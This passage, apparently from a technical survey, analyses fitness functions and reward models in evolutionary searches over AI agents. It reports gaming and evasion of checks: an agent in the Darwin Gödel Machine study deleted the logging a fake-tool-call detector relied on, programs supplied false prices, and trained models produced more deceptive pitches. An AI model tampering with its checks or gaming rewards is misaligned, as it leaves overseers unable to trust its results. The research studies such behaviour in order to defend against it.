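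Even when all candidates do the same tasks, so that the constants cancel, tasks with wide score gaps can dominate the average. Suppose candidate C scores 1 point above the baseline on nine tasks and 10 points below it on the tenth, while D matches the baseline on all ten. D has the higher average score gap (0 versus −0.1), but C has the higher average predicted win rate (66% versus 50%).

Which result is right depends on why C lost the tenth task. If the reward model gave C a low score only because of the format, C is the better agent. If C deleted the user's files, the win rate is misleading, because a loss counts the same however severe it is. Severe failures therefore need a separate check.

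Win rates also become less useful as the population improves. Candidates that score 4 and 5 points above the baseline have predicted win rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference that random variation can easily obscure. Developers can then switch to a stronger baseline, but they must rescore the surviving candidates against it, since win rates against different baselines aren't comparable. Win rates don't correct the reward model's biases, whichever baseline developers use, because subtracting the baseline's score removes an error only if that score contains the same error.

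### Combining tests with a reward score

Suppose agent A passes 90% of its tests and agent B passes 60%, but a reward model scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which agent ranks higher depends on how the fitness function combines the two measures.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | B wins, 0.775 to 0.75 | A high reward score can make up for failed tests |
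| Gate at 80% of tests, then reward score | A wins, since B is out | A candidate just below the gate gets no credit |
| Pareto ranking | Both stay | The search also keeps the best exploit |
| Cheap screening, then costly evaluation | Depends on both stages | The cheap stage can reject a good candidate |

A weighted sum is simple, but its weights are hard to choose. In this example, A wins once the tests' weight exceeds 54%, and few developers could justify choosing 50% over 55%. Narimani and Emami (2026) note in *GA-Agent* that engineers usually set such weights by trial and error, or run a second search over them that can require 10 to 100 times as many evaluations. Their method, in which a language model revises the weights and other settings after each run, met every target on eight control problems. Because the fitness function kept changing, they had to compare runs using a separate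 measure that didn't depend on the weights. A developer who adjusts the weight of a reward score between runs also needs such a measure.

Some reasonable compromises can never have the highest weighted sum. An agent that passes 75% of tests and has a reward score of 0.75 is more balanced than A or B, but one of those two has a higher total whatever the weights.

A gate rejects any candidate that fails a fixed requirement, however high its reward score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement in AlphaEvolve, where only correct programs that also rank near the top return to the population. But early candidates may all fail, which leaves the search with nothing to select. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* therefore recommends a penalty based on the share of tests passed instead of a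 simple pass or fail, so that the search can repair broken programs step by step. Performance measurements begin only once a program is correct. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), an AI system for machine learning engineering, lets programs without a positive reward become parents only for debugging.

A gate needs enough tests to be reliable. If a gate requires agents to pass 80% of tests, an agent that passes 75% in the long run has a 41% chance of clearing it with 20 tests and about a 15% chance with 100. In a search that tries hundreds of such agents, many will get through.

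Pareto ranking avoids weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the search keeps every candidate that no other dominates. It would keep the balanced agent with 75% and 0.75, along with A and B. Jin and Branke report that when the scores are noisy, some methods replace this strict rule with the probability that a candidate is dominated.

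Pareto selection eliminates fewer candidates as the number of measures grows. Among 100 candidates with independent scores, an average of about 5 survive with two measures, 14 with three and 28 with four. The candidate with the highest reward score always survives, because no other candidate beats it on that measure. If it got that score by exploiting the reward model, a Pareto search will keep it as a parent however many tests it fails, unless a gate removes it before the ranking.

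Screening applies measures in sequence, mainly to save money. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) evolved the prompts that an LLM judge uses to assess recordings of agents at work. Each new prompt first had two trials on a single recording, and only prompts that scored above 0.01 went on to five trials on each of 15 recordings. A broken prompt therefore used only 2 trials instead of 75. The low threshold makes a good prompt unlikely to fail by bad luck. A reward model could serve as a stricter screen, but it would then remove good candidates that it scores too low, and no later stage could bring them back.

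Every stage also needs enough task runs. Nguyen and colleagues used an optimiser that tested each change on a small batch of tasks and, if the results improved, rescored it on a larger set. When they divided 64 runs equally among the four parts of the instructions, each part got 16, which was too few for the optimiser to accept any change. Using 32 runs on the control rules alone produced the 76.1% success rate reported above. With 64 runs on those rules, the rate was 72.4%, which was not significantly different from the original 64.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

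### Why weight alone doesn't determine influence

In a weighted sum, a component's influence depends on its weight and on how much its values vary across the population. If every candidate passes 90% of the tests, the tests can't affect the ranking, whatever their weight. The table shows how each component's influence can change during a search with equal weights, assuming that test results and reward scores vary independently.

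| Stage of the search | Standard deviation of test pass rate | Standard deviation of reward score | Share of fitness variance due to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4% |

Although the weights never changed, the reward model went from having little influence on selection to almost completely determining it. This is likely to happen whenever a search works, because selection removes the candidates that fail the tests and the remaining ones have similar test results. The shift comes late in the search, when real improvements are scarce and error makes up a larger share of the score.

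One response is to divide each component by its standard deviation in the current population, so that equal weights give the components equal influence. But a candidate's fitness then depends on the rest of the population, so the search must recalculate it whenever the population changes, as *Frontis-MA1* does after each new program. Rescaling can also magnify differences that are due to chance. If an agent passes each test 90% of the time, its pass rate on 200 tests has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the whole spread of pass rates in the late stage. Multiplying those differences by five to match the spread of the reward score would mostly amplify noise.

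A fitness function can use tests to reject unacceptable candidates, then use a reward model to rank the rest. This makes the shift from tests to reward model explicit, so the developer knows from the start that the reward model needs most of the scrutiny.

### One complete design

The methods above can work together in a single search. The numbers in this outline are examples for a developer to adjust:

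1. Set aside separate tasks for the search, for the finalists and for a last test, and choose a baseline agent.
2. Run each candidate in an environment it can't alter. Reject it if it crashes, exceeds its permissions or passes fewer than 80% of the tests.
3. Have five reward models compare the remaining candidates' outputs with the baseline's, and rank the candidates by a lower confidence bound on the win rate.
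4. In each generation, have annotators compare the outputs of the three leading candidates and three random ones with the baseline's. Remove any leader whose human win rate is far below its predicted one.
5. Retrain the reward models on these comparisons and rescore the whole population.
6. At the end, have people judge the five best candidates on the finalists' tasks, and choose the winner from their judgments.
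7. Throughout the search, track the leading candidate with a held-out evaluator that never affects which candidates survive.

The environment in step 2 matters because a candidate may tamper with the data the check relies on. Oved and colleagues found programs in a network-planning task that supplied their own false prices. The plans delivered all the data, and rerunning the programs reproduced the false scores. Only a comparison with the real network revealed the problem.

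The lower confidence bound in step 3 is the average win rate minus a penalty for uncertainty. One version is

L = W − k√(s² + W(1 − W)/n),

where W is the average win rate over the reward models, s is the standard deviation between them, n is the number of tasks and k sets how cautious the search is. Suppose k is 1 and n is 200. One candidate has win rates of 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72% from the five models, and another has 50, 55, 85, 90 and 95%. The averages are 70% and 75%, but the lower bounds are 66% and 54%, so the first candidate ranks higher. More tasks would shrink the second term under the root but not the first, which reflects disagreement between the reward models. As with any ensemble, errors that all five models share don't appear in the bound.

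Step 4 includes the leading candidates because exploits collect among them, and judging them finds errors that selection has already begun to reward. It also includes random candidates to measure how accurate the reward models are on the population in general. Rescoring everything in step 5 prevents a candidate from surviving on a high score from a reward model that has since been corrected.

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning in repeated cycles while leaving the reward model frozen. The agent improved at first, but by the third cycle it was exploiting the reward model. When they resumed training the reward model in each cycle, the early reward hacking fell substantially.

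Separate experiments support most of these parts, but in other settings:

| Part of the design | Where researchers have tested it | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and independent checks | Oved and colleagues' audit of programs from evolutionary searches | That gates remain effective when a reward model ranks the survivors |
| Win rates against a baseline | The cancelling of constants follows from the Bradley-Terry formula | That win rates improve an evolutionary search |
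| Lower confidence bound | Coste and colleagues tested similar penalties in best-of-N and reinforcement learning, with simulated annotators | That it works for evolving agents |
| Re-evaluating the leaders | Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff's experiments on two benchmark problems | That human judgments can replace an exact fitness function |
| Fresh labels | Reinforcement learning, including Christiano and colleagues' robots and games | How many labels an evolutionary search needs |
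| Held-out evaluator | Nguyen and colleagues tested finished agents on held-out tasks | That a second learned evaluator would expose exploits of the first |

The whole combination is also an inference, and its parts may interact badly. For example, a strict gate and a cautious bound could together leave too few different parents for the search to progress.

The held-out evaluator can be a group of experts with more time than the annotators, or a reward model with a different base model and different labels. If fitness keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the search has probably begun to exploit the reward models and should stop. This evaluator stays useful only if developers rarely act on its results. If they use it to compare 20 equally good candidates and the standard error is 3 percentage points, the top scorer will appear about 5.6 points better than it is. Even using it to decide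 when to stop the search is a mild form of selection, so step 1 reserves tasks for a final test.

A developer should also compare the design with plain best-of-N sampling on the same budget of tokens (the units of text that language models process). In Oved and colleagues' runs, each program from an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the prompt contained earlier programs. When the token budgets were equal and exploits were removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, the margin was 23 to 28%. Sampling had almost stopped improving at that budget while evolution was still gaining, so a larger budget might favour evolution more. But if the score came from a reward model, a larger budget would also give the search more chances to find the model's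 errors.

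## What has happened when searches selected on learned scores?

Searches that select on human, learned or simulated judgments have found higher-scoring candidates, but the evidence that these are also better is mixed. A reward model that filtered research ideas could do only limited harm, because a program scored whatever passed the filter. A simulated audience, which had more influence, favoured sales pitches that real people also preferred, but the pitches were no more honest and in some tests contained more false claims.

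### People as the fitness function

In interactive evolution, a program shows people a set of candidates, such as pictures or tunes, and they choose which ones survive. People tire quickly, which is one reason Jin's survey gives for training a model of their opinions instead.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps people in this role. It evolves reward functions for three simulated tasks: driving a car, running on two legs and opening a door with a robotic hand. GPT-4 writes each reward function as a Python program, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it. People then watch 30-to-40-second clips of two policies and pick the better policy or call a tie. Elo, the chess rating system, turns these choices into a fitness score for each policy. The system keeps a new reward function if its policy scores at least the average of its group.

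Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward function. Hazra and colleagues report that the resulting policies outperformed those trained with other methods of reward design.

REvolve gives Elo ratings only to policies that people have watched, so it has no reward model whose errors the search could exploit. However, every new candidate needs fresh human judgments, whereas a reward model could score it without them. Comparing every pair among 16 policies once would take 120 comparisons, or about 2.3 hours of viewing if the clips play one after the other.

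People can also miss faults. A driving policy that crashes once every ten minutes on average would not crash in about 94% of 35-second clips, so even careful viewers could rate it highly.

### Evolving a reward function

REvolve searches for a reward function, which is different from using a reward model to select candidates. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, define the first kind of search as finding the reward function R that maximises

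F(A(R)),

where A is a fixed algorithm that trains a policy on R, and F is a fixed measure of how well that policy does the task. In REvolve, human choices supply F. In most similar systems, a program does.

| | Evolving a reward function | Selecting with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes during the search | The program that computes the reward | The answers, prompts or agents |
| What decides survival | How well a policy trained on that reward does the task | The reward model's score |
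| Cost of scoring a candidate | A full training run | Running the candidate and the reward model |
| What happens to an exploitable reward | The policy exploits it, does the task badly, and the search drops the reward | The search keeps the candidates that exploit it |

The last row shows why success in the first kind of search is weak evidence about the second. In the first kind, a faulty reward function is one of the candidates, and the task measure F can reveal the fault, although the search can still go wrong if F is itself faulty or incomplete. In the second kind, a faulty reward model determines which candidates are kept.

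Evolved reward functions can beat expert ones by the chosen measure. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on six simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that rewarding only completed tasks gives 0 and using an expert's reward function gives 1. Their method averaged 2.49, but most of that lead came from one task with a robot arm and a cabinet, where the expert's reward function worked badly. The other five tasks averaged about 1.36.

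*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows what an incomplete measure can miss. It describes a search that evolved reward functions for a robot that moves through crowds. To avoid training a policy for every candidate, the first stage checks how closely each reward function's ranking of recorded journeys matches a ranking by simple rules based on success, progress and collisions. Later stages train small policies, then full ones.

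In the harder of two test settings, the final policy reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 89.4% for a policy trained on a hand-designed reward, and its collision rate was lower (4.5% against 7.9%). But the robot spent more of its time intruding on people's paths, which the first-stage rules do not measure. The share was 7.7% against 4.2% in the harder setting and 8.9% against 3.1% in the other. Policies from two other automated methods also intruded more than the one trained on the hand-designed reward.

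### AlphaResearch: a reward model as a filter

*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) put a learned reward model inside an evolutionary search. A language model proposes an idea for solving a mathematical problem, and the reward model scores the idea. If the score is too low, the system drops it. Otherwise the language model writes a program, and a fixed evaluator checks and scores the result. Later ideas build on earlier ones and their results.

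The reward model learned to predict a paper's average reviewer rating from its abstract, using 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On 100 papers from a later year, it correctly predicted whether the rating was above 5.5 in 72% of cases. Three experienced researchers were right in 65% of cases and GPT-5 in 53%. With only 100 papers, the 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the model's lead over the human researchers is uncertain.

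Before this training, the base model was right only 37% of the time. Reversing all its answers would have given 63%, so the improvement over that simple rule may be smaller than the improvement over random guessing.

AlphaResearch beat the best human results on two of eight problems, both about packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. For 32 circles, it reached a sum of 2.939, compared with 2.936 for the human record and 2.937 for AlphaEvolve. It fell slightly short on four others, and on the remaining two it never improved on its starting program, which already equalled the human record.

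A program computed these totals, so errors in the reward model could not have produced a false record. They could only have made the search waste computation on bad ideas or discard good ones.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter on the first 400 rounds of circle packing. It rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 led to programs that failed to run and 43 to programs that worked. They call this 71.5% accuracy and take it as evidence that the reward model generalises beyond conference papers.

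That figure means little without the failure rate for ideas in general. The researchers also report that 28.9% of ideas for circle packing ran successfully. If this is a share of the ideas that passed the filter, 71.1% of those failed, and rejecting ideas at random would have worked about as well as the reward model. If it is a share of all ideas, including the rejected ones, only about 54% of the ideas that passed the filter failed, so the reward model did help. The paper's wording fits the first reading better but does not rule out the second.

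Running without an error is also a low standard. A search's result depends on its few best candidates, and any of the 43 working programs might have led to a better packing. Yu and colleagues don't report a final packing score for the system without the reward model, so the ablation (a test that removes one component) doesn't show whether the reward model improved the result. A stronger test would let both versions run the same number of programs and compare the best packings they found.

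AlphaResearch also outperformed OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on four problems. It beat ShinkaEvolve, which filters out programs that are too similar to earlier ones, on three of the four. These comparisons can't isolate the reward model's effect either, because AlphaResearch, unlike the other two, also writes out an idea before the program.

In another comparison, the reward model scored AlphaResearch's ideas higher than those of an agent guided only by program results. But AlphaResearch had used the same reward model to choose which ideas to build on. The higher scores show that the search moved towards what the model favours, which would happen whether or not the ideas were better.

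### Learned measures of difference

A search can also use human judgments to determine which candidates differ. Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of good candidates instead of the single best one. One common method, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into groups by their behaviour and keeps the best one in each group.

Suppose a search for short stories groups them and keeps the highest-scoring story in each group. It has two happy stories, with quality scores of 9 and 8, and a sad one with a score of 5. If it groups them by mood, it keeps the 9 and the 5. If a learned measure of difference mistakenly puts all three in one group, the sad story is dropped. If the measure separates the happy stories because one has more dialogue, both are kept, although readers may see little difference between them. An error in such a measure can therefore keep a story that would otherwise have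 lost to a better one, without changing its quality score.

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) reports that diversity measures learned from human feedback worked better than those learned without it and compared well with hand-designed ones. They also made an image generator's output more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) combined a similar measure with MAP-Elites and found that it matched human requirements much better than one learned from the data alone. These comparisons come closer than AlphaResearch's ablation to showing what human judgments add, but they concern variety, which does not guarantee quality.

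*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model to score quality in a search that produced opinion pieces and short stories. The paper's co-authors and selected colleagues then rated the texts without knowing how each had been made. Blind rating kept them from knowingly favouring a method, but they may share the designers' idea of a good text, so their ratings are limited evidence of what other readers would like.

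### Selection by a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from outputs selected for an audience's approval. Their Stanford study used two open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles.

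For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on each version and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The audience was a prompted model rather than a trained reward model, but its choices served the same purpose.

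Picking the better of two outputs is very mild selection. It gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, although the training that follows may move the model further.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These numbers need care:

- **Sales.** The simulated customers bought nothing. The 6.3% means that they preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in about 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model, instead of 50%.
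- **Deception.** The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.
- **Training method.** The two figures come from different methods. Imitation alone gave the 6.3-point gain, along with a 5.7% relative rise in misrepresentation. Text feedback gave a gain of 5.9 points and the 14.0% rise.

The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is also too small to mean much. GPT-4o checked each model's pitches for 1,024 products against the product descriptions three times. The counts differed in only one round, when it flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two rounds, it flagged 26 pitches from each model.

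Other results are stronger, but they differ in direction. The table shows results for text feedback. One version of the audience had personal biographies, and the other had only demographic details such as age and income.

| Model and task | Audience | Win rate against untrained model | Outputs with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
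| Llama, sales | Demographic details | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |
| Qwen, sales | Biographies | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | Biographies | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | Biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | Biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, while Llama's became less common. With the demographic audience, populist language and sales misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

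The study also can't show how much of the increase came from selecting popular outputs. When Qwen learned only to imitate the winning pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, yet its win rate was just 50.1%. Training a model on its own writing may by itself make false claims more common. A third model, trained on pitches chosen at random, would have separated this effect from that of the audience's choices.

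El and Zou checked the sales result with people. Participants chose pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The simulated audience therefore predicted people's preferences well, and an ordinary check of human approval would have shown an improvement.

The simulated customers could approve inaccurate pitches because they saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the description never mentioned silicone. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment had the same weakness, because its reward model had no access to the passage. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more about the product and penalise such inventions. A search could check each pitch against its description before asking an audience to choose.

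### When programs keep the score

A search can also exploit a programmed score, so gaps between score and quality don't always come from learned judgments. AlphaEvolve uses programs as evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using it to evolve search strategies, which can then look for mathematical constructions without further calls to a language model. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, which prevents the simplest kind of tampering, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* warns that the score may still rise gradually by chance without real progress.

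*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code, while the underlying language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of working agents. Any of them can become a parent, but those with high benchmark scores and few offspring are more likely to. After 80 rounds, the best agents scored much higher on SWE-bench and Polyglot, the two benchmarks used for selection.

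| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| All Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain on Polyglot shrank from 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection to 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, as in the earlier example with 100 candidates. The remaining gain and the transfer to a different benchmark show that the agents had also improved. One change the search found was to have the agent make several attempts at a task and a language model choose the best. This added a learned judge to the agent, but the search still used tests to select which agents to keep.

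A side experiment produced a clear case of reward hacking. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without using the tool. To detect this, the researchers inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the tool call was probably fake. The researchers scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

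One agent scored 1.67 by detecting and removing invented tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that logged the markers the detector looked for. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking functions from them. Such hacking was more common when the agents could see those functions.

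Hiding the evaluator did not protect it, because the agent controlled the records the evaluator relied on. Li and colleagues' search for reward functions avoids this problem by keeping both the evaluator and its records outside the agent's control. A learned evaluator would need the same protection, since it too can evaluate only the record it receives.

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to which agent should produce offspring. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search with a measure based on a clade, which is an agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as a way to approximate the ideal of a Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial.

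### Does evolution hack rewards less than reinforcement learning?

From their experiment on shortening answers, Qiu and colleagues claim that their evolutionary method is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, because it rewards a neighbourhood of similar models. The formula for updating a model's weights θ shows how:

new θ = θ + α × the average of Zₙεₙ over all the copies.

Here εₙ is the random change that produced copy n, Zₙ is that copy's rescaled score, and α sets the step size. Because the scores come from altered copies, the method raises the average reward of those copies, whereas the researchers say reinforcement learning improves a single model.

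Suppose honest behaviour earns a reward of 1 and survives any small change to the weights. An exploit earns 3, but a copy that loses the exploit earns only 0.5.

| Share of nearby copies that keep the exploit | Average reward near the exploit | Average reward near honest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A method that evaluates only the exact weights would select the exploit in every row. One that averages over the neighbourhood would select it only when more than 20% of nearby copies keep the exploit. Averaging therefore gives some protection against fragile exploits but none against sturdy ones.

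A language model can probably still exploit many of a learned reward model's errors after a small change to its own weights. For example, if the reward model overrates lists or confident answers, a language model that writes them will usually keep doing so after such a change. A model trained with the evolutionary method would then learn the same bad habit. This is an inference from how the method works, because Qiu and colleagues' test of reward hacking used a programmed reward for length rather than a learned one.

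Their other main experiment shows that the evolutionary method is a strong optimiser. It used Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and a program can check the arithmetic. The method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 55.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 51.3%. The researchers used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model, so the comparison does not seem to favour their own method.

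Rewarding correct sums leaves little room for reward hacking, so these results don't test the claim. They suggest that the method could find a learned reward model's errors efficiently if those errors were robust enough. A direct test would be to train one language model with each method against the same learned reward model, stop both runs at the same proxy reward, and have people compare the answers.
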